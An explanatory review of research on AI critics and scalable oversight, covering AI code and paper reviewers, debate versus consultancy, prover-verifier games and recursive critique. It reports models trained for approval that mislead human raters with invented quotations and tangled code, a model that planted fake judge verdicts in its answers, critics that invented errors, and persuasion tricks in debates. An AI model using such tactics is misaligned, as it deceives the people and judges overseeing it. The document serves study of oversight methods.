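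Anthropic reports that 54% of its pull requests now receive substantive comments, up from 16% before it introduced its Code Review tool. The tool reports problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 problems per change, and in 31% of changes of under 50 lines. In one case, it caught a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken the login system of a live service, and the engineer said afterwards that they would have missed it. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average.

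The rise from 16% to 54% suggests that more changes now get a close reading. Anthropic's engineers were producing three times as much code as a year earlier, and reviewers had only skimmed many pull requests. But the figure measures comments, not prevented bugs. Anthropic leaves approval of changes to people. Its documentation shows a separate label, "Nit", for minor findings, so an engineer in a hurry can read the more serious ones first.

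The largest independent study is *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026). It examined comments by three AI reviewers, Copilot, Cursor and Codex, on several hundred public Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The researchers counted a comment as useful if a person marked the discussion as resolved or wrote that the problem was fixed. By this standard, 71% of the comments (37,512 of 53,086) were useful. They also cite earlier research in which 60–70% of AI comments remained unresolved, so the result depends heavily on the setting and on what counts as useful.

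Marking a discussion as resolved is even weaker evidence than changing the code, because a programmer can do it just to tidy up the page. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) makes this point and distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing the discussion and repairing the fault. Programmers at the company Beko marked 73.8% of automated comments as resolved, and the same caution applies to that figure.

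Only about 7% of the unresolved comments received any reply. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of the resulting discussions and found that the most common reasons given for leaving a comment unresolved were that it was wrong or that the programmer had chosen the design deliberately. People were more likely to resolve comments that came with replacement code, and less likely to resolve long or complicated ones.

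In many projects, the AI reviewer may have no human reviewer to assist. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) summarises earlier studies, which found that most AI-written pull requests got no review and that Codex alone opened more than 400,000 pull requests on GitHub within two months of its release. If nobody else reads the code, the AI critic is the only evaluator, and the evidence that critics help human evaluators does not apply.

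### An AI review for every paper

Scientific conferences have a similar problem, with far more papers than careful reviewers. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw. They also found that many reviewers consult AI regardless of the rules. At the ICML 2026 conference, one group of reviewers could use language models to understand papers and polish their own wording, but not to criticise the papers. In a later survey, 36.5% of this group admitted to at least one forbidden use.

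The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence gave its reviewers clearly labelled AI critiques. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of 22,977 papers received one AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system used GPT-5 to examine a paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could search the web for related work and run code to check the mathematics. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it, without giving a score or recommending a decision. The reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI paid as a sponsor.

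Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews, rating statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising new points. But respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors (by 0.22). When reviewing code, CriticGPT had likewise found more errors than humans did, but also raised more minor issues and made more mistakes.

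In written comments, people complained most often that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Others objected to nitpicking, excessive length, misreadings and a shallow grasp of the research field. One author said the reviews tended towards "exhaustive checklists" with too little sense of which problems mattered most.

Overall, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Authors were more enthusiastic than committee members, perhaps because a long list of possible improvements helps someone revising a paper more than someone deciding whether to accept it. Only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. People chose whether to respond and knew which reviews came from AI, so the ratings partly reflect their attitudes to AI. Because every paper received an AI review, the pilot had no comparison group to show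 whether the reviews improved decisions.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on planted errors, much as McAleese and colleagues had tested CriticGPT. A language model inserted 783 errors into published papers, and another model judged whether each review identified the error. The full system caught 64% of them, while a single request to review the paper caught 43%. The system was weakest on errors about a paper's significance. The stage that looked for these caught 53%, but the finished reviews mentioned only 45%, so the system left out some errors it had found.

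### What scientists thought of each criticism

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, checked whether individual criticisms were right, which a survey about whole reviews cannot show. They had 45 scientists spend 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from three AI models, which could read the supplementary files and any code submitted with the paper. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and, if so, whether it was significant and came with enough evidence.

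| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of their criticisms met all three standards. Only GPT-5.2's lead on this combined measure was statistically significant.

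The comparison favours the models in one respect. They could make at most five criticisms per paper and had to support each with quotations, while human reviewers had neither restriction and made about nine on average. A reviewer who lists every small correction will have a lower share of significant criticisms. In absolute numbers, the best human reviewers received 544 ratings that met all three standards, about twice as many as GPT-5.2's 259.

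In their written comments, the scientists most often praised the models for checking statistics and methods, and next most often for reading the submitted code. In a paper on quantum physics, GPT-5.2 compared the main equation with the code and found that readers could not tell which version of the method the researchers had used. The scientist who assessed this criticism was impressed and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes too long.

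The most common weakness was criticism that didn't account for what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing everything an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. This was true, but researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, usually keep such material internal, and the scientist called the objection irrelevant. The models also made excessive demands and reported things as missing when they were in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 complained that an air pollution study had not corrected a known bias in its climate models, although the paper described the correction and gave the equation. An editor could settle this complaint by finding the passage, but would need to know particle physics to dismiss the objection to the CERN paper.

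About a quarter of the models' criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made, and 82% of these were correct. An AI review can therefore add something to a human panel, though a second AI review adds less. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper by two different models, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers.

### Advice for reviewers and teaching assistants

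At the ICLR 2025 conference, the AI commented on the human reviews instead of the papers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected half of about 45,000 reviews to receive suggestions from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It suggested making vague objections specific, pointed out answers in the papers that reviewers had overlooked, and flagged unprofessional remarks. When one reviewer asked how a method performed on the language model Llama, the system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

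Reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews 26.6% of the time, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Thakkar and colleagues then chose 100 revised reviews in which the reviewer had adopted most of the suggestions. Two researchers compared these with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Across the whole experiment, reviewers adopted only 17.7% of suggestions.

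The suggestions did not significantly change average scores or the acceptance rate, which was 32.3% with suggestions and 30.8% without. This is unsurprising, because the system was meant to clarify reviewers' objections, not add new ones. It also rarely corrected misunderstandings, since it could do so only when it was certain and could quote the relevant passage.

A trial with students' essays comes closer to the way raters used CriticGPT. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 11 teaching assistants commented on drafts by 354 economics students. Each teaching assistant had AI help for one of two assignments. For every item in the marking scheme, GPT-4o highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the requirement and suggested a comment. Unlike the form CriticGPT's raters used, the comment box stayed empty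 until the teaching assistant inserted a suggestion or wrote a comment.

The assistants reversed 11.3% of GPT-4o's judgements, so they did not just accept them all. In first drafts, they reversed 4.7 judgements per essay for one assignment but 0.7 for the other, which had clearer marking criteria. They said they preferred the AI to be too strict, because checking a false alarm was easier than noticing an omission.

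Students' essays improved by 23 percentage points on average between drafts when the assistants had AI help, and by 17 points without it. However, GPT-4o scored the essays using the same procedure that had produced the suggestions. If it wrongly decided that an essay lacked something and the assistant passed this on, a student who added it would gain marks for a needless change. An expert who checked 60 essays agreed with about 85% of GPT-4o's scoring decisions, so such mistakes were not rare.

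The students later took a test of what they had learned, marked by people who did not know which type of feedback each student had received. Scores did not differ significantly by type of feedback. AI help did not save the assistants any time either, although they wrote more comments with it.

### Critics and the training of new models

Much less is known about OpenAI's own raters, for whom it built CriticGPT. OpenAI announced in June 2024 that it was beginning to integrate such critics into their work, but gave no timetable or figures. Writing a year and a half later, Trębacz and colleagues do not say whether raters use critics now. They do say that OpenAI relies on automated checks when it trains models to write code, so a model can learn there from a critic's verdict without anyone reading the critique. Neither the announcement nor the later account gives the share of ratings that still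 come from people, with or without help, and both leave open whether assisted rating became routine or automated graders largely replaced it.

Programmers who use the code reviewer may also be taking over part of the raters' job. Trębacz sees their reactions and code changes as a possible training signal for recursive reward modelling. A programmer who maintains the code has more reason than a hired rater to check whether a comment is right. But a critic trained on these signals would be rewarded for any comment people act on, including an easy nitpick, and would learn nothing from a bug nobody noticed. Trębacz warns against prioritising what is easy to measure over the worst possible outcomes.

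## Do critiques still help when a model is trained to convince the rater?

A critic trained on people's reactions is rewarded when its comments convince them. Being right is the surest way to convince people who can check every comment, but when they can't, a false objection that sounds right earns just as much reward. The model whose answers are under review has the same incentive to sound right.

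Two versions of the `/safedir` function show why this is hard for a rater to notice:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| How the function checks the path | `startswith()` | `os.path.commonpath` |
| Critique | "`startswith()` only compares characters, so the function also opens files in `/safedir_private`." | "`commonpath` only compares characters, so the function also opens files in `/safedir_private`." |
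| Is the critique true? | Yes | No |

The second critique would be true of `os.path.commonprefix`, a similarly named Python function that does compare characters. Both critiques point to the same line, give the same reason and use the same example, so a rater who can't run code has to know the library to spot the mistake. Raters who can run it will find the mistake in a minute.

Suppose half of all programs are flawed and a critic objects to every program. At first, raters accept 80% of its true critiques and 30% of its false ones, so 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 73%, of the accepted critiques are true. Training then makes the critic more persuasive, and raters accept 90% of the true critiques and 80% of the false ones. The critic's reward rises for both kinds, but only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%, of the accepted critiques are now true. That is close to the 50% a rater would get right by calling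 every program flawed.

Knowing about the planted bug gave CriticGPT's raters some protection against this, but only for claims about that bug.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

The clearest evidence that training a model for approval can mislead people comes from a study of answers rather than critiques. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, September 2024) tested two small models of about seven billion parameters each. One read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve difficult problems.

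The researchers trained both models with standard reinforcement learning and never told them to deceive anyone. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on people's judgments of arguments about this kind of question. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model for any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

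Thirty-five freelancers judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, which they could run, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The sample was 250 questions per task.

| Task and reward | Rise in the share of answers people approved | Wrong judgments, before and after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
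|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. A developer who looked only at approval would have seen steady progress in all three cases. In the second row, people were wrong more than half the time.

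One question was about open-access publishing. Before training, the model supported the wrong answer with a rambling argument about publishers' income. After training, it supported the same answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so people relied on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but tended to fail the first test a person tried.

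Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. People spent as much time on the trained models' answers as on the others, or slightly more. When the researchers rewarded a model for correct answers, it became more accurate and misled people far less often. The short time limits probably made the evaluators easier to fool, though raters who label thousands of answers often work quickly too.

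The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that planted flaws are a good substitute for the flaws that training for approval produces. An earlier detection method, which uses a model's internal activity, was almost perfect at spotting bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. But it did little better than chance on the programs that misled people in this experiment. A critic trained on inserted bugs might have the same weakness, but the experiment did not test critics.

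Those models are now old, but a much stronger one has since behaved similarly towards an AI judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on a weaker model's verdicts alone, it began adding remarks to its solutions that were made to look like comments from the judge or a critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A person would probably notice a fake verdict in the middle of a solution, so this trick may not work on human raters.

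### Training answers to be easy to check

Developers can also reward a model for answers that are easy to check. OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., July 2024). The researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. As this training went on, people who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate.

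The researchers then trained the model against a much smaller one, the verifier, which scores how convincing a solution is. Each round has three steps:

1. The researchers train a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. They train the larger model, the prover, in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role it earns a reward for solutions that are incorrect and convince the verifier.
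3. They add the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the next verifier's training data.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. The helpful solutions became more accurate, and people judged them faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often. But the model never became as accurate as the one trained only for correct answers, a gap the researchers call a "legibility tax".

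People also became worse at spotting flaws in sneaky solutions, which suggests that solutions that fool a small model can also fool a person. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study may have had design flaws. They suggest using the sneaky model to produce flawed answers for training critics, which would automate work that CriticGPT's raters did by hand.

The method needs problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody can tell which solutions should get the helpful reward. It also seems to need a verifier of the right size. Training became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth the size of the prover, measured by training computation, and a verifier as large as the prover stopped getting harder to fool. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

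More recently, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc considered what a person can safely accept from a model that may be trying to persuade them. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), they propose that the person choose a series of small checks, reject the model's claim if any check fails, and accept it only after enough have passed. The model's eloquence then gives it no advantage, provided each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim.

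One of their examples is a claim that a model has correctly multiplied two large tables of numbers, A and B, to get C. Instead of repeating the multiplication, the person picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and checks whether the result matches the list multiplied by C. A wrong C fails this test at least half the time, so it passes five independent tests at most 1/32, or about 3%, of the time. The researchers also allow for human mistakes in the checks, but they tested the approach only with models standing in for people. Few of the claims that raters judge come with such a test, and there is none for whether a summary left out something important.

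### Giving each answer an opponent

Where no such test exists, another model can argue against the persuasive one. Experiments on this usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues alone. A typical debate has four steps:

1. The researchers assign opposite answers to two models.
2. Each model presents its case to a judge.
3. The models respond to each other over several rounds. In some versions the judge can ask questions.
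4. The judge chooses an answer.

Consultancy follows the same pattern with one model:

1. The researchers assign an answer to the model, the consultant. Half the time it is the wrong one.
2. The consultant presents its case.
3. The judge asks questions and the consultant responds.
4. The judge decides whether to accept the answer.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared debate with consultancy on 121 claims about COVID-19, including one about whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o argued each case using reference material that the researchers supplied, and the judges took part in 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

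In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues reported a similar comparison on less familiar topics in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their 507 participants, split across five conditions, judged statements about science and technology. One question was whether the Frontier supercomputer was the first public machine to reach "exascale" speed or only "petascale", a thousand times slower. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

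| Study | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning correct beliefs. Judges with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. Sceptical judges improved with both methods, and debate's 4.7-point advantage for them could be due to chance.

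The true improvement in the newer study is probably smaller than the measured 16 points. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the rise may be a return from an unluckily low start. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, the 9-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy has a standard error of nearly 8 points. The debate group's gain is statistically significant, but its advantage over consultancy is less certain.

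AI judges did not benefit as reliably. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the stronger judges learned little from the debates because they already knew most of the facts, while the small ones could not evaluate the arguments. This matters for training because developers who use debate to produce many ratings will probably need a model as the judge.

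### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

Critics of these comparisons object that consultancy is artificially weak because half the consultants argue for the wrong answer, while a debate always includes someone arguing for the right one. A real assistant would usually give the answer it considers correct, and would be right much more than half the time.

The COVID-19 results show how much this matters. Judges ended up correct in about 84% of the sessions in which the consultant argued for the truth, and in about 37% of those in which it argued for a falsehood. If these rates stayed the same, the judges' accuracy with a consultant that is right with probability p would be:

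accuracy = 0.84 × p + 0.37 × (1 − p)

With p at 50%, this gives about 60%, close to the reported result. With p at 70%, consultancy does as well as debate, and with p at 90% it reaches 79%, well ahead of debate. The rates would probably change, since people trust a consultant more if they know it is usually right, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot than assigned ones.

Julian Michael, who helped introduce the comparison, explains the reasoning behind it in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Consultancy is a stand-in for RLHF, and the even split means a judge who always believes the consultant will be right 50% of the time. Any accuracy above that must come from the judge. With a consultant that is right 90% of the time, a judge could score 90% by agreeing with everything, which is higher than the 79% in the calculation above but involves no oversight.

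The even split also shows how judges do when a persuasive model is wrong, which is the case oversight has to handle. In the COVID-19 study, judges did 14 points worse with a debate than with a truthful consultant, but 33 points better than with a consultant arguing for a falsehood. Debate therefore serves more as protection against being misled than as a way to get the best average result, and its value depends on how often the model would otherwise mislead people.

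In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that judges became more accurate as models learned to win debates. They did not find this improvement when they trained models to persuade a judge with no opponent arguing against them.

A fairer comparison lets the single model choose its own answer, which researchers call open consultancy. Elasky and colleagues used this stronger baseline in May 2026, when they tested whether a critic helps a weaker model reward a stronger one. The critic was also free to agree with the answer. They ran tests on code and on 120 visual logic puzzles. On the puzzles, adding a critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 14.0 points for a pair of Gemini models and 15.7 for a pair of Claude models. Counting a Qwen pair that also benefited, three of the five pairs showed a clear gain. The objection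 therefore doesn't explain away the benefit of an opponent, though two pairs showed no benefit.

In the three successful pairs, most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, a drop of 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many correct ones as before. This is the more useful improvement for training, where missed flaws do the most harm. A second consultant gave no such benefit on code, so the improvement did not come just from using more computation.

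In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge seemed to stop checking once it had a critic. It worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of the reviewed correct verdicts without the critic, but in only 16–31% with it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, adds a mathematics test and concludes that a judge has to be above some level of ability before debate helps.

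### Persuasive tricks inside a debate

An opponent can point out a false claim, but the judge still has to recognize the better argument. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can outweigh the better argument. In each debate, one model accused the culprit in a detective story and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgment, using memorable early framing, logical fallacies, needless jargon or extra length.

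Each of 369 judges read one debate. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. The experiment was too small to show which tricks worked. The debates covered only four stories, which the judges had not read, so they could not look up the evidence themselves.

Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so the average trick would probably have a smaller effect than the one they measured. But training would select tactics in much the same way, by keeping whatever changes a judge's mind. Only one side used tricks in each debate. If training taught both sides to use them, the tricks might cancel out, or the judge might have to choose between two misleading cases.

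### What does a reply add to a critique?

With a single critique, the rater sees no reply to the critic. Saunders and colleagues' two-step debate test had this form, and so does an unanswered code review comment. In the `commonpath` example, someone could reply that the critic has confused two functions and give the rater a line of code that shows the difference. This would help even a rater who had never heard of either function, as long as they could run the code.

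Replies have made little difference when critics had no training in persuasion. When Elasky and colleagues removed every speech after the critic's opening statement, the judge gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time in the three pairs where debate helped. Almost all the benefit came from the first independent objection. For a single rating from an untrained critic, a critique without a reply takes less work and is apparently just as good.

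Replies to the critic became useful when the critic had learned to make false claims and the judge could not easily check them. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the other model had misread the problem, often in bold or capital letters. When the other model could reply, the judge stayed accurate for longer, and the solutions became almost as accurate as those produced by training with the stronger judge and no reply. Early trials with the stronger judge had found no advantage in a reply.

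In its replies, the answering model also used bold text, capitals and accusatory language aimed at the critic. But the judge focused more on the mathematics than it had without the replies, perhaps because it went back to the solution when a quotation was disputed.

The effect of training also depended little on the models' instructions. Critics told to confirm correct solutions learned the same adversarial habits as critics told to attack. Models told to give wrong answers gradually ignored the instruction, because correct answers were easier to defend. When the researchers also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, it kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge kept believing them, yet the other model's answers still improved about as much. Training can therefore improve answers while the critiques remain untrustworthy, which is a problem for anyone who wants to show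 those critiques to people.

No one has yet run a comparable experiment with human raters, in which a trained critic argues with and without a reply. The closest evidence is mixed. Recchia and colleagues saw signs that reading arguments for both answers made people less willing to follow a wrong model, while the fact-checkers in Google DeepMind's study gained nothing from seeing both sides. Neither study let the two sides respond to each other. A reply helps most when the dispute comes down to something the rater can look up or run, and much less when a long argument contains a flaw that neither side can locate.

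## Can critiques help people judge work they could never check themselves?

Critiques can help people judge work beyond their own ability, as long as they can still check the critiques. Whether they can depends on the work, and also on their knowledge, time and tools:

| What the person can do | Example | Experiments so far |
|---|---|---|
| Check the work alone, given enough time | Compare a summary with a short story | The 2022 experiment with summaries and most reviews with CriticGPT |
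| Check the work only after someone points out the flaw | Confirm a security hole that no programmer had thought of | Hard competition problems, where the critic missed the bugs |
| Not check the flaw even after someone points it out | Weigh a claim that a policy will harm the economy in 30 years | Some of the law, medicine and Lojban questions that Recchia and colleagues gave to non-experts |

Better tools can move a task up the table, as being able to run code does for the false claim about `commonpath`. Most of the positive results come from work that people could have checked themselves, so they provide little evidence about work that people can check only with a critique, where a critic would be most valuable.

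### How critics extend a person's reach

The main reason to expect more from critics is an analogy from complexity theory, which Irving and colleagues proposed for debate in 2018 and Saunders and colleagues applied to critiques. In the analogy, the person is like a computer limited to polynomial time, which means the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. The model has unlimited computing power, but the person can't simply trust it.

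The problems that the limited computer can solve alone form the class P. Training a model on example answers written by a person stays within this class. The class NP contains problems for which the limited computer can check a solution, even if it could never find one. 3-SAT, the logical-formula task from the 2022 measurements, is in NP. With 50 true/false variables there are about a quadrillion combinations, but checking one only requires reading through the clauses. RLHF extends to problems like these because raters only have to recognise a good answer.

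Critics make it possible to judge a more demanding kind of claim: "There is an answer to which no valid critique exists." An example is the claim that someone can write a version of the file function that never opens a file outside `/safedir`. With a critic, a rater could test it like this:

1. A model writes a program.
2. The critic looks for a path, and an arrangement of folders and links, that makes the program open a file outside `/safedir`.
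3. The rater runs the program on the critic's example. If an outside file opens, the critique is valid and the program fails.
4. If the best possible critic can't find a working example, none exists, and the program passes.

With a perfect critic, the rater would have to check only one example. Without the critic, the rater would have to rule out every possible input. An alphabet of 64 characters allows about 10³⁶ paths of 20 characters, even before counting folders and links.

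Saunders and colleagues match training methods to levels of what complexity theorists call the polynomial hierarchy:

| What the person has to recognise | Method | Level | Claim the person can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the person writes the answer | Imitation | 0 | "This is the answer." |
| A flaw in an answer | RLHF | 1 | "There is an answer with no flaw that the person can find." |
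| A valid critique | RLHF with a critic | 2 | "There is an answer to which no valid critique exists." |
| A valid critique of a critique | RLHF with critics of critics | 3 | "There is an answer for which every critique has a valid rebuttal." |

Having people rewrite answers step by step may not get beyond level 0, because they still have to produce each improvement themselves.

Debate extends critique into an exchange that lasts as many turns as needed. In theory, this lets a judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. If a debate has six turns in total and ten possible moves at each turn, there are a million possible debates, but the judge reads only one.

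*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how critiques could help a person judge a large pull request. The critic says a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The model that wrote the code defends it by tracing the function step by step. The critic objects that a library call in one step behaves differently, and the model cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live system uses a different version of the library. The judge now only has to look up a version number, without understanding the rest of the pull request.

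### What the argument assumes

The argument relies on a perfect critic, because work that passes a weaker one is much less certain to be correct. Suppose half of a model's programs are flawed and the critic finds a flaw in 60% of those. Of the programs that pass, 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%, are still flawed. If the critic finds a flaw in 95% of the flawed programs, the figure drops to about 5%.

The judge must also never accept a false critique, because a sound answer has to survive every possible critique. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one false critique in 1,000, and a critic can choose from 1,000 false critiques of a sound program. If the judge's mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of those critiques would succeed, and a critic trained to persuade will tend to find it. Zhang and colleagues point out that formal work on debate often avoids this problem by treating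 human judgements as correct by definition.

A flaw must also be short enough to show to a person, and people must agree that it is a flaw. On matters of taste, every answer may draw criticism from someone. Saunders and colleagues suggest that critics could still be useful, because people could choose the critiques that matter to them without having to think of them all themselves.

### Critiques of critiques

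People who can't judge a critique might still be able to judge a critique of it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They compare it to a manager reviewing subordinates' assessments without going through every detail.

They use "critique" more broadly than OpenAI does. Their critic reads two worked answers to a multiple-choice question, compares them and gives its own answer. At the next level, someone reads two such critiques and the original answers, then answers the question. A third level repeats the process.

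In one experiment, people did all the work. The 32 participants had bachelor's degrees, and most had worked full-time labelling data. They had up to 20 minutes per question and answered 64 questions of each type:

| Task | Answering directly | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
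| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | not tested |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | not tested |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | not tested |

Accuracy rose at every level, but so did the work behind each answer. One critique of critiques builds on two answers and two critiques, so it takes about as much work as five direct answers. A majority vote among five direct answers was right 81.8% of the time in mathematics and 83.6% on the civil service questions. Two levels of critique were more accurate than that vote by 8.8 points in mathematics but by only 2.3 points on the 64 civil service questions, which is between one and two questions.

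The participants could also have worked out many of the answers themselves, and those at higher levels had more of other people's work to read. The experiment shows that reading this work can be useful, but not that people can judge a critique of a critique when they understand neither the question nor the first critique.

Another experiment came closer to that situation. The same people judged answers and critiques from two Qwen2.5 models on harder mathematics and English questions, where the models did better than people working alone:

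| Task and model | Person alone | Model alone | Person judging answers | Person judging critiques | Person at the third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

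People were more accurate than the model output they were judging in 10 of the 12 comparisons. But the extra levels didn't help consistently, and accuracy fell at the third level in three of the four rows. The percentages are consistent with 64 questions per test, so each fall is one to three questions and could easily be chance.

The choice of questions also favoured the method. Wen and colleagues left out every question that a model always got right or always got wrong, because its outputs would have been too uniform to test the method. But oversight has to deal with questions that a model always gets wrong. On those questions, its two answers may share a mistake, and its critiques may then support that mistake.

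The researchers saw this problem when models did all the judging. As a critic, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached the right answer only 1.1% of the time when both answers were wrong, compared with 55.5% when one was right. Further levels didn't fix either weakness. These models are now old and weren't trained for this task, but extra levels can't be expected to recover information that every earlier level missed.

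### What happens as the gap in ability grows?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify the problem by treating oversight as a game between a weaker model, the guard, and a stronger one that tries to get past it. They tested many pairs of models and scored each model's skill in each role on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

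The researchers then related skill in each game to general ability, for which they used rankings based on people's votes between chatbots.

They also considered a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. Smaller steps are safer individually, but every step has to succeed. Suppose a game gives the guard a 400-point advantage against an equally capable opponent, and the final opponent is 400 points stronger than the first guard. Skill in the game rises point for point with general ability:

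| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps are best in this invented example. Dividing the gap further makes each step safer, but adds too many chances to fail. For the real games, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates across a gap of 400 points:

| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
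|---|---|---|
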